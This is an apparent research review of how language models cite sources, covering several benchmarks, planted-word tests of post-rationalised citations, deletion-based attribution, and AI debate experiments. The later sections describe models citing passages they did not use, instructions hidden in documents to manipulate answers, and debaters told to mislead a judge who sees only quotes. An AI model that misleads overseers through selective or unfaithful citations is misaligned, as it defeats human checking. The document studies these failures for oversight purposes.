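SourceCheckup, an automated audit from Stanford University published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the web pages a model cites support its medical statements. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, a post about the earlier preprint, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. That model is now old, but the problem persists. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on medical questions. A model classified only 47.1%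 of the 12,175 statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

These rates are not directly comparable with those from Johns Hopkins. A whole web page is more likely to support a claim than a short quote is, so a claim that passes SourceCheckup's test could easily fail the stricter one.

The kind of failure also differs. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations to real sources in models' answers to biomedical research questions, and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. In the Johns Hopkins study, partial support was about as common, at 43% of the claims with an exact quote, but the quotes supported no part of the claim for fewer than 2%. Giving the model a few relevant sections may have prevented most citations to wrong sources, but the model still often quoted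 too little to support the whole claim.

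## CiteControl and answers that rest on several passages

For some claims, even a longer quote would not be enough, because the evidence is in separate documents. Buchmann and Gurevych give an example in which one document says Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and another reports a coup in Kinshasa. An answer that says there was a coup in the country's capital needs to cite both. A correct answer that cites only the report of the coup has incomplete evidence.

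Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure and separate it from response failure, where the answer itself is wrong. No citations can fully support a wrong answer, so a test that mixes the two does not show whether a model needs to answer better or cite better. Their benchmark, CiteControl, released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, therefore scores citations only on questions the model answered correctly.

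### Known evidence among twenty documents

Each question comes with about twenty short, numbered documents. The model answers in a word or phrase and adds the numbers of the documents needed to verify it. The researchers know which documents those are, and they chose four sets of questions that relate the answer to its evidence in different ways:

| Set | Documents | Evidence needed | Does the evidence contain the answer's words? |
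|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Paragraphs written for the test | One paragraph | Yes |
| BoolQ-M | Passages with fictional names, for yes-or-no questions | One passage | No |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia paragraphs | A chain of two to four | Only the last in the chain |
| NeoQA | Fictional news articles | Two, in a chain or combined | One of them in a chain; neither when combined |

A chain, or multi-hop, question works like the Kinshasa example. One MuSiQue question asks when the institute that owned *The Collegian* was founded. One paragraph names the owner, and only the other contains the answer, 1960. In a combined question, the documents contribute equally. For example, one NeoQA question asks how much time passed between two events. Each article gives one date, and the model has to calculate the gap, 28 days.

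The score is filtered recall, which is evidence recall averaged over the correctly answered questions:

filtered recall = average of (evidence passages among the first k citations) / (evidence passages for the question)

Here k is one more than the number of evidence passages, so a model can make one wrong citation without losing marks, but it cannot get full marks by citing all twenty documents.

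The table shows filtered recall for a small model, two mid-range models and a strong one. The open models' figures come from a later experiment in the same study, which ranked citations by the model's confidence instead of by their order in the answer.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
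| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

When an answer needs only one passage, every model here except the smallest almost always cites it. GPT-5.2 never missed it, but even GPT-5.2 leaves some passages out when an answer needs several. Because of the filter, each model is scored on a different set of questions. A weak model's set probably contains more of the easy ones, so the true gaps between models may be wider than the table shows.

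An average of 87.0 also makes incomplete citation look rarer than it is. GPT-5.2 cited incomplete evidence for 504 of its correct answers on MuSiQue, which has 2,417 questions. That is at least 21% of its correct answers, and probably more than a quarter, since it didn't get every question right. In those 504 answers, it gave one citation too few on average, and 88.8% of the citations it gave were correct.

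### The missing link

Models usually cite the passage at the end of the chain and leave out the ones that lead to it. Buchmann and Gurevych compared the wording of the MuSiQue answers with each paragraph. On average, the last paragraph in the chain contained 97% of the answer's words. The linking paragraphs contained 7% to 12%, about the same as the irrelevant ones (10%). A model looking for a source for "1960" can easily match it to the paragraph with the founding date, but nothing in that answer points to *The Collegian*.

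A lack of shared words between the answer and the passage doesn't explain the omissions by itself. On BoolQ-M the answer is only "yes" or "no", and most models still cite the right passage. NeoQA is more informative because it includes both chain questions and combined questions, where neither article contains the answer. For most models, recall of the linking article in a chain was lower than average recall on combined questions. One obvious match seems to make a model less likely to cite the other passage it needs.

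CiteControl gives little support to Tang and colleagues' explanation that citations are weak because models answer from memory. On MuSiQue, models cited more of the evidence for questions they could answer without any documents. On the two single-passage sets, the effect varied by model.

A citation can contain the answer without showing why it is correct. Suppose the client asks which company must insure the goods in transit, and the model answers "Northgate Freight" and cites a schedule to the supply contract. The schedule defines "the Carrier" as Northgate Freight, but the duty to insure is in clause 30, which refers only to the Carrier. An auditor who looks for the company's name in the schedule will find it and may move on, but one who checks every part of the claim will notice that the schedule doesn't mention insurance, and can search for the word. A pipeline that splits the contract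 into chunks can lose the connection if the two passages go to different calls. A single call that receives both passages may use both but cite only one.

An auditor is most likely to miss the link when they already believe it. Most people who follow the news know that Kinshasa is a capital, so they would accept the report of the coup as complete evidence. The same habit is risky with a contract. If an amendment has moved the duty to insure from the Carrier to the supplier, the schedule still names Northgate Freight, and no citation leads the auditor to clause 30 or its amendment.

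The test format probably makes the problem worse. In CiteControl, models are told to answer in a phrase without explanation, so the link never appears in the answer as a separate claim. A longer answer might include the claims that clause 30 requires the Carrier to insure the goods and that the Carrier is Northgate Freight. Each of those claims needs only one passage, and models are good at citing single passages. The benchmark does not test whether asking for the steps separately would solve the problem.

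### Adding attention and search

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to recover the missing passages. Their framework, Citention, gives each document a score from several methods:

- **Generated citations.** The score is the probability with which the model wrote the document's number. A document it did not cite gets 0.
- **Attention.** Software measures how much attention the words of the answer pay to each document. A model has many attention components, called heads. One variant averages all of them, another uses only the 16 or 32 heads that best pick out relevant documents in training examples, and a third weights the heads so that the score predicts how much the answer's probability would change without the document.
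- **Search.** One search engine compares words and another compares meanings. Both use the question as well as the answer, so they have some chance of finding the link.

A simple linear formula combines the scores:

combined score = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + b

M₁, M₂ and so on are the scores from the methods. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on questions with known evidence. The software then cites the k documents with the highest combined scores. Filtered recall rose considerably on the questions that need several passages:

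| Model | MuSiQue, generated | MuSiQue, combined | NeoQA, generated | NeoQA, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 76.8 | 8.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 80.9 | 61.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 89.8 |

The methods make different mistakes. For the Qwen3 models on MuSiQue, attention helped most in finding the passage that contains the answer, while searching by meaning was best at finding the passages needed for the earlier steps of reasoning.

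Some of the gain probably comes from citing more. The models tend to cite too few documents, whereas the combined method always returns one more than the question needs, and filtered recall doesn't penalise unnecessary citations. The method also has to be given the number of passages the question needs. An auditor with a new contract doesn't know this number, and would have to choose one and read all the passages returned.

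The researchers also tried Citention on scientific papers and government reports. They always took the two highest-scoring passages and had a small model judge whether they supported the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of supported statements rose from 46.3% to 65.1% on the papers and from 59.0% to 84.6% on the reports. Attention alone did slightly better on both. For Qwen3 32B, the combination made almost no difference on the papers and raised the share by 9.5 points on the reports.

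Outsiders cannot compute attention scores for GPT-5.2 or Claude because that requires access to the model's internals, but they can use search on any model's answer. On MuSiQue, searching by meaning found 71.8% of the evidence for Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers, while the model itself cited 54.3%. An auditor could run such a search with the question and answer about Northgate Freight, and the results might well include clause 30.

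### Does it hold for longer inputs?

Twenty short documents contain far less text than a 300-page contract. The closest test of multi-hop questions on a longer text is in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which gave models inputs of about 241,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, a third of the supply contract. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave a correct answer with the correct evidence for 28% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 8%. Sonnet answered 82% of the questions correctly, so for most questions its answer was right but its evidence was wrong or incomplete. As in CiteControl, models often cited only one of the two passages they needed.

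The omission therefore persists in longer inputs, and the scores are much lower. But the questions, models and scoring rules all differ from CiteControl's, so the lower scores may not be due to length alone. Sonnet's answers improved from 68% to 82% correct when it had to give evidence, whereas in the LongCite experiments, asking general-purpose models for citations made their answers worse.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 real PDF documents in English and Chinese. The documents average 40.6 pages, and about half of the questions come with more than one document. Most models receive the pages as images. They cite evidence by giving the coordinates of a box around a complete paragraph, table or figure.

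An answer passes only if a model judge gives it at least 4 out of 5 for correctness and its citations also pass. The citations pass if the boxes match at least 60% of the essential evidence, or if the judge gives them at least 4 out of 5 for how well they support the answer. The second route gives credit for good citations that the benchmark's makers did not expect. Ma and colleagues call the share of answers that pass "strict attributed accuracy".

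| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Essential evidence on a cited page | Essential evidence inside a matching box | Answer and citations both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers of the twenty models tested, but 41% of its answers failed the joint test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest pass rate, and Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest among the open models.

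Citations to the wrong page or the wrong element caused 35% to 52% of the failures, depending on the model, while imprecise box edges caused only 1% to 5%. In the rest, the answer itself was wrong. If the 35% to 52% range holds for GPT-5.4, between 14% and 21% of all its answers were correct but cited the wrong place.

One of the failures involves a question about the hourly rates of two kinds of staff if the parties to a contract use every one-year extension. The contract allows up to five extensions, and a table of optional years gives the rates, starting at $170 for a technical lead. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but put its box around a different pricing table, which had a rate of $145 where the answer had $170. An auditor who followed the citation would probably conclude that the answer was wrong. Gemini gave the same rates and cited the right table.

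Evidence spread across several documents was harder to cite. Gemini's recall of essential evidence fell from 68.9% when the evidence was in one document to 55.3% when it was in several, although its answers were only slightly worse.

The open models scored low partly because Ma and colleagues had to shrink the page images to fit these models' context windows, which made the images blurrier. When they halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its pass rate dropped from 22.5% to 11.8%, but its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Qwen3-VL-235B also served as the judge. On 200 samples, the average scores it gave were close to those of human experts, but it may still have disagreed with them on individual answers.

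### When a fact appears in several places

All these scores depend on someone marking the right evidence beforehand. As in the FullCite tests, a good citation counts as a miss if it points to an unmarked copy of the fact, such as a summary of key terms that repeats clause 14's 60-day notice period.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined how often this happens. For 420 questions from two existing benchmarks on long documents with charts and tables, they looked for every place that establishes each required fact. In one example, a chart on page 7 of a report shows the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The same figure appears in the text of page 7 and twice on page 34, but the benchmark accepts only the chart.

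In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions in the main sample had at least one such copy. In MMDocRAG, models choose from 15 passages and images, and for 28.1% of the questions an option outside the official evidence supplied a required fact by itself. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one. Claude did the labelling, and two people who checked 60 questions found that it had missed some copies. The true rates may therefore be closer to a third, though this correction is based on few questions.

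When Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems on MMDocRAG, they found that 29.3% of the official quotes counted as missed contained facts covered by a copy the system had cited. Another 31.0%, such as table captions, contained no required fact. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 9th to 19th. It cited almost five quotes per question and had gained points under the old rules for citing the same fact several times.

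This objection is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. CiteControl mostly excludes copies. For RepliQA and NeoQA, it uses irrelevant documents that do not contain the answer or the required information. It uses MuSiQue unchanged, and MuSiQue's labels are less reliable. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026), a model judged whether retrieved paragraphs answered each step of a MuSiQue question. It judged that they did for 81.7% of steps when the marked paragraph was among them, and for 15.0% when it was not. So a marked paragraph sometimes lacks the fact, and an unmarked one sometimes contains it. However, the model was slightly too strict compared with human labels, and the paragraphs came from a search of a larger collection, where copies are more likely.

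Some of GPT-5.2's missing citations on MuSiQue may therefore be harmless. But faulty labels would not explain its shortfall on NeoQA, or why models there cite less of the chain than of the combined evidence.

This objection applies more strongly to the low scores in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, because its questions draw on news articles and different outlets often report the same facts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50 points lower when a correct answer also had to come with correct evidence. If 60% of the apparent omissions were harmless, as on MMDocRAG, about 20 points of that gap would remain. This is a rough estimate, and 60% is probably too high here, because MMDocRAG's options come from a search for relevant passages, which tends to collect copies.

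CiteVQA reduces the problem by accepting any citation that the judge considers good support, but its method of choosing questions may cause another by excluding those whose evidence appears more than once. To find the essential evidence, software hides one relevant element at a time and checks whether a strong model still answers correctly. If two elements state the same fact, hiding either one changes nothing, so neither counts as essential, and the benchmark drops questions with no essential element. Yuan and colleagues have not audited CiteVQA, but they found that a benchmark built in a similar way had kept 68% of the questions whose evidence had no copies and only 37% of those whose evidence did.

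The researchers also measured how misleading it can be to hide a single passage. They gave four models six pages that included a copy of the required fact. When they hid the official evidence, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every copy they had found. Many answers depended on a fact in the document but not on any one passage.

Copies of a fact can help an auditor. If the model cites the summary of key terms, a text search for "60 days" will probably also find clause 14. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, searching for a fact's key words or numbers found 88% of the pages with copies, but three-quarters of the pages returned were irrelevant. A second copy also doesn't make the answer more current, since the amendment on page 280 overrides both the summary and clause 14.

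## Planted phrases and whether the cited passage was used

CiteControl gives a citation credit for pointing to the right evidence, whether or not the model used that evidence to reach its answer. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer first, then find a document that agrees and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and point out that a model that took the fact from the document would produce the same answer and citation. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to cause it. A single output cannot show whether the document helped to cause the statement, so researchers change the input and run the model again.

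### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages. Their questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, a search supplied five passages of about 100 tokens each. The researchers took a short statement from the model's answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they ran the model again. The added phrase gives no evidence for the answer, so they took a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

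| Where the researchers planted the words | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The old statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the rates seem to be based on those answers alone. The 12%, for example, is 116 of 936 cases, although the researchers had prepared 1,344. As a share of all attempts, the 57% would be about 36% to 40%.

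The 57% is the highest of three rates from one model on one dataset, and it measures how often the model followed planted words. It does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, though *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as the share of citations that current systems post-rationalise. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement, so in some cases it may have kept the original citation and added the doctored passage.

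### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control and a stricter format, in which every sentence must end with exactly one citation. A citation to the doctored passage therefore replaces the original one.

In one example, the model is asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answers Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 is a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers then add "Heath Ledger plays the", four words from the model's answer, to the end of passage 4. The model gives the same answer but now cites passage 4, although passage 1 is still there and unchanged.

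To find out how much of this effect comes from the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

In the main version, the researchers put the planted words into a passage that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Removing the words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers set the model to give the same output for the same input, so the control rate is 0 by design. On Natural Questions, the model followed the planted words in 52 of 371 cases, so Attr = 14.0% − 0% = 14.0 percentage points.

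The control makes a great difference when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate before planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. That high rate results from the selection and does not show widespread post-rationalisation. On Natural Questions, Attr, the rate after planting minus the control rate, is 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 points. When the researchers counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the control rate fell to almost zero and the effect was 10.6 to 19.7 points.

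The 55% for Command R+ also comes from passages the model had already cited. Wallat and colleagues tried to match the statement as well, so the artefact may not explain their figure, but they ran no control that could rule it out.

In a third version, Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. Without the words, the models cited this passage in 17 of 7,625 cases. Planting them raised the basic model's citation rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. So the words have an effect even in an unrelated passage, though a smaller one than in a passage the search had returned.

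### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. These agents learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them when an automatic check found their final answer correct. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its searches. None of the three received rewards for citing the passage it had used.

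All four models received the same five passages and could not search for more. The table gives Attr for the main version of the test, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Basic model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

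On the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, the basic model followed the planted words in 145 of 1,123 cases, or about one in eight. The rate is lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers, but the researchers can't tell which of these differences lowers it. A rate measured on one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and none of the four datasets consists of contracts.

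Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful by this measure. Search-R1 and ReSearch scored a few points above or below the basic model, which could be chance. R-Search scored higher on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, half the basic rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The setting was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search in several steps and might cite passages differently if they chose them themselves. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the basic model, so their rates come from different sets of questions.

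### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment does not quite establish their conclusion that four planted words were enough to make the model cite a source it had not used. With those words added, passage 4 is a text about the Joker that contains "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, so the model may have used the fragment as evidence, however poor. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and have not checked by hand how often it applies.

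The first citation may be faithful even if the second is not. Suppose the model took Ledger's name from passage 1 in both runs, then cited the passage whose words best matched its sentence. This method would pick passage 1 in the first run, but the planted words would lead it to the wrong passage in the second. The first citation would still be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, because passage 1 supports the answer and helped to cause it. The test would have exposed a careless method of choosing citations, though one that usually picks the right passage.

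Conversely, a model could answer entirely from memory, then read the passages carefully and cite one that supports the answer. It would ignore the planted words and pass the test even though every citation was post-rationalised.

The test does measure how strongly wording determines which passage a model cites. CiteControl also suggests that wording matters, since its models mostly cited the passage that contained the answer's words. In the supply contract, "60 days' notice" might occur in clauses on termination, price changes and late deliveries, and a model that matches words could easily cite the wrong one. An auditor would catch this by checking whether the cited clause supports the answer. Five passages of 100 tokens contain far fewer such near matches than 300 pages do, so the rates for a contract could be quite different.

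van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model one short document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", with a question about Uganda's capital, and compared this with a run in which the document was irrelevant. They then copied the model's internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, to see which ones changed its tendency to add a citation. The match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question had a strong influence. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs parallel to answering.

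One result fits that suggestion well. When the researchers amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how far answering and citing overlap. The comparison also favours their conclusion about matching names, because the relevant and irrelevant documents were similar in structure and differed mainly in the people, places and things they mentioned. Even a model that read carefully would have had to rely on those names to tell the documents apart.

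van Dort and Heuss argue that researchers have to look inside a model to judge faithfulness, because its outputs can be identical either way. That is true of one output, but changing the input can still reveal a good deal. Wallat and colleagues propose a condition that they did not test: if someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or turn to other evidence. An auditor could change 60 days to 75 in a copy of clause 14 and ask the question again. If the answer becomes 75, the model took the number from that clause. If it stays at 60 and still cites clause 14, the number came from somewhere else, such as another page or the model's training.

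### Deleting sentences at random

Another option is to delete text and measure the effect on the original answer. Removing one sentence at a time would take about 6,000 runs for the contract, assuming 20 words a sentence. This method also fails when a fact appears more than once in the text, as happened when Yuan and colleagues hid single passages.

ContextCite removes many sentences at once. For each claim, it works as follows:

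1. Software makes shortened copies of the document, keeping or deleting each sentence at random, so that about half remain.
2. For each copy, the model calculates how probable the original claim would be. It doesn't have to write a new answer.
3. Software converts each probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the log odds from the sentences present. The fitting method sets the weights of most sentences to zero.
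5. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores.

The method needs few runs because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 shortened copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences. They tested the method on Wikipedia articles and news stories with two small models. Its scores predicted the effect of deleting text at least as well as several alternatives did. Attention did nearly as well with Llama 3 8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, so there is reason to be cautious about using it to judge what a model used.

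Random deletion also works better when the contract repeats information. Suppose the log odds of "60 days" are 4 (a probability of 98%) if the shortened contract contains clause 14, a summary that repeats its notice period, or both, and −2 (12%) if it contains neither. Removing only clause 14 leaves the log odds at 4, so the clause would score 0. With random deletions, the log odds average 4 across the shortened contracts that contain clause 14. Half of the others contain the summary, so their average is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. Clause 14 therefore gets a weight of about 3, the difference between these averages, and so does the summary.

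### Necessity and sufficiency

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to improve the citations that a model writes. They score a citation in two ways. In the formulas, r is the claim, C the whole document, E the cited sentences and C \ E the document without them:

necessity = ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C \ E)

sufficiency = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C)

reward = necessity + sufficiency = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C \ E)

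Necessity is high if the model becomes much less likely to generate the claim without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is high if the model remains likely to generate it when given only those sentences.

Take the claim that Northgate Freight must insure the goods in transit, which needs both the schedule and clause 30. Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.80 with the whole contract. With invented but plausible numbers for the rest, the scores would be:

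| Cited text | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule | 0.04 | 0.20 | 3.00 | −1.39 | 1.61 |
| The schedule and clause 30 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |
| The whole contract | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.38 | 0 | 4.38 |

The schedule looks like a good citation if only necessity is measured, because the model can't name the company without it. Its low sufficiency shows that the citation is incomplete, which is the failure CiteControl found most often. But citing the whole contract earns the highest reward, and that citation is useless to an auditor. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that cites more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

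They started from LongCite-8B and had it propose ten lists of citations for each claim, of which about five were different on average. Software kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 documents to train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, so that it could write better citations without the extra runs. On LongBench-Cite, the benchmark from the LongCite project, the results were:

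| Method | Citation F1 | Average span |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, run again | 73.8 | 84 tokens |
| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 | 93 tokens |
| Further training | 77.9 | 106 tokens |
| Both | 79.1 | 95 tokens |
| ContextCite, 32 deletions | 64.3 | 93 tokens |
| ContextCite, 256 deletions | 68.9 | 101 tokens |
| Claude's Citations feature | 81.3 | 89 tokens |

Longer citations explain only a little of the gain. On questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, always choosing the longest candidate raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1. Using necessity alone raised it to 66.6, sufficiency alone to 67.0, and the combined reward to 68.8. The further training barely changed the correctness of the answers.

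The result for Claude's citation feature, tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a rare outside measurement of it. Chuang and colleagues had to split the Chinese texts into sentences themselves, because the feature otherwise cited passages of about 800 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also much larger than LongCite-8B.

LongBench-Cite measures whether citations support their claims, not whether the model used them. SelfCite's gains therefore show that, at least in these tests, citations chosen for their influence on the model also tend to support the claims better. The ContextCite results suggest the same. Its citations for Llama 3.1 8B's answers were chosen only for their influence, yet with 256 deletions they scored higher than the 65.6 that GPT-4o scored when it wrote its own citations.

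SelfCite also complicates the view of Wallat and colleagues that citations added after the answer are unfaithful by design. It chooses citations after the claim is written, but does so by measuring what the claim depended on. Such a citation may well be more faithful than one the model wrote on its first attempt.

Both methods need the probability that a model assigns to a particular sentence, and a commercial provider may not disclose it. They also give a low score to a citation that fully supports its claim if the model had already learned the fact in training.

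### Whether an auditor needs to know

If the auditor only wants to know whether a claim about the contract is right, it is enough that the cited passage supports it, whether or not the model used that passage to write the claim. Lawyers often remember a rule first and look up the authority afterwards, which doesn't make the authority any weaker. If 40 citations are too many to read, the auditor can check a random ten to estimate how many of the 40 support their claims, however the model produced the citations.

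Wallat and colleagues object that it can be hard to judge whether a source supports an answer in law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may trust an answer because it appears to come from them. A faithful citation, meaning one to a passage the model used, wouldn't remove this danger, because the model can still misread the passage. A reader who can't judge the passage isn't helped by knowing that the model used it.

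Requiring strict faithfulness can also rule out good citations. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance decision that cites paragraph 7 of a document, and accepts the citation only if the decision would change without that paragraph. By this rule, citing clause 14 for the notice period fails whenever the summary repeats the period, because the answer would be the same without the clause, even though clause 14 is the better authority.

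The case for faithfulness is stronger when an auditor wants to know why the model gave its answer. Worledge and colleagues note that checking facts against sources does little to help correct a model that gets them wrong. Deleting passages from the context may reveal which one the model misread. It can also expose text hidden in a document to manipulate the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in their test documents, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. An auditor who reads only the cited clauses would probably never see the instructions.

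Llama 3 8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the sentences ContextCite scored as most influential than when given the whole text. An auditor could read the same sentences alongside the model's citations.

Faithfulness helps less with omissions. Proof that clause 14 caused the answer "60 days" does not show that the model took the amendment on page 280 into account. ContextCite might give a hint, because its weights can be negative. If the amendment made "60 days" less probable without changing the answer, it would get a negative weight, because removing it would make "60 days" more probable. An auditor could look for sentences with negative weights, although the uses Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested rely only on the highest weights. An amendment that had no effect on the model would get a weight of zero, like thousands of irrelevant sentences.

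A cited passage can support an answer even if the model didn't use it, and this difference matters most for the answers nobody has checked. Suppose a company wants the notice periods from 50 supply contracts, and an auditor checks three answers. All three are 60 days, and the cited clauses support them. If the model read the clauses, it will probably also get the contract with 45 days right. If it gave 60 days because that period is common, it will get that contract wrong. The auditor can test this by changing the period wherever it appears in copies of the three contracts and running the model again. The test requires only the model's answers, not its probabilities. With a single long-context call per contract, it takes three more runs, each on a whole contract. A chunked pipeline needs less computation, since only the merge and the calls that received the changed pages have to run again.

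## Debates in which the judge sees only quotes

Researchers who study AI debate tell models to mislead the reader. Nobody did that in the tests described so far, though the models sometimes cited the wrong clause or quoted too little. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who couldn't have settled the question alone decides which to believe. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

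In the test, researchers let the debaters read a story but showed the judge only the debaters' arguments and chosen quotes. The judge is in much the same position as an auditor who reads the quotes in an answer about a contract but never opens the contract.

### Two debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and each had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, while readers with unlimited time got them right. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team.

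A debate goes as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and estimates how likely each is to be right.
2. The debaters write opening statements, one for each answer, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. Each reply has up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes. Yellow highlighting tells the judge that a quote matches the story word for word.
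4. The judge ends the debate at any point and gives a final estimate.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who assigns the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25, one who assigns it 50% with no extra rounds scores −1, and one who is confident in a wrong answer scores far lower.

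For comparison, the researchers used a format they call consultancy. A single consultant who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories but had language models do the arguing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. A string search marked each quote as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotes. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgements on 47 questions.

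The table gives the share of questions that judges got right:

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

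People who can read the story get about 89% of such questions right, and human judges in the second study came close to that without reading it. The 60% figure for people without help comes from a separate test with 24 other questions. Michael and colleagues did not run such a test, but their judges nearly always started close to 50%.

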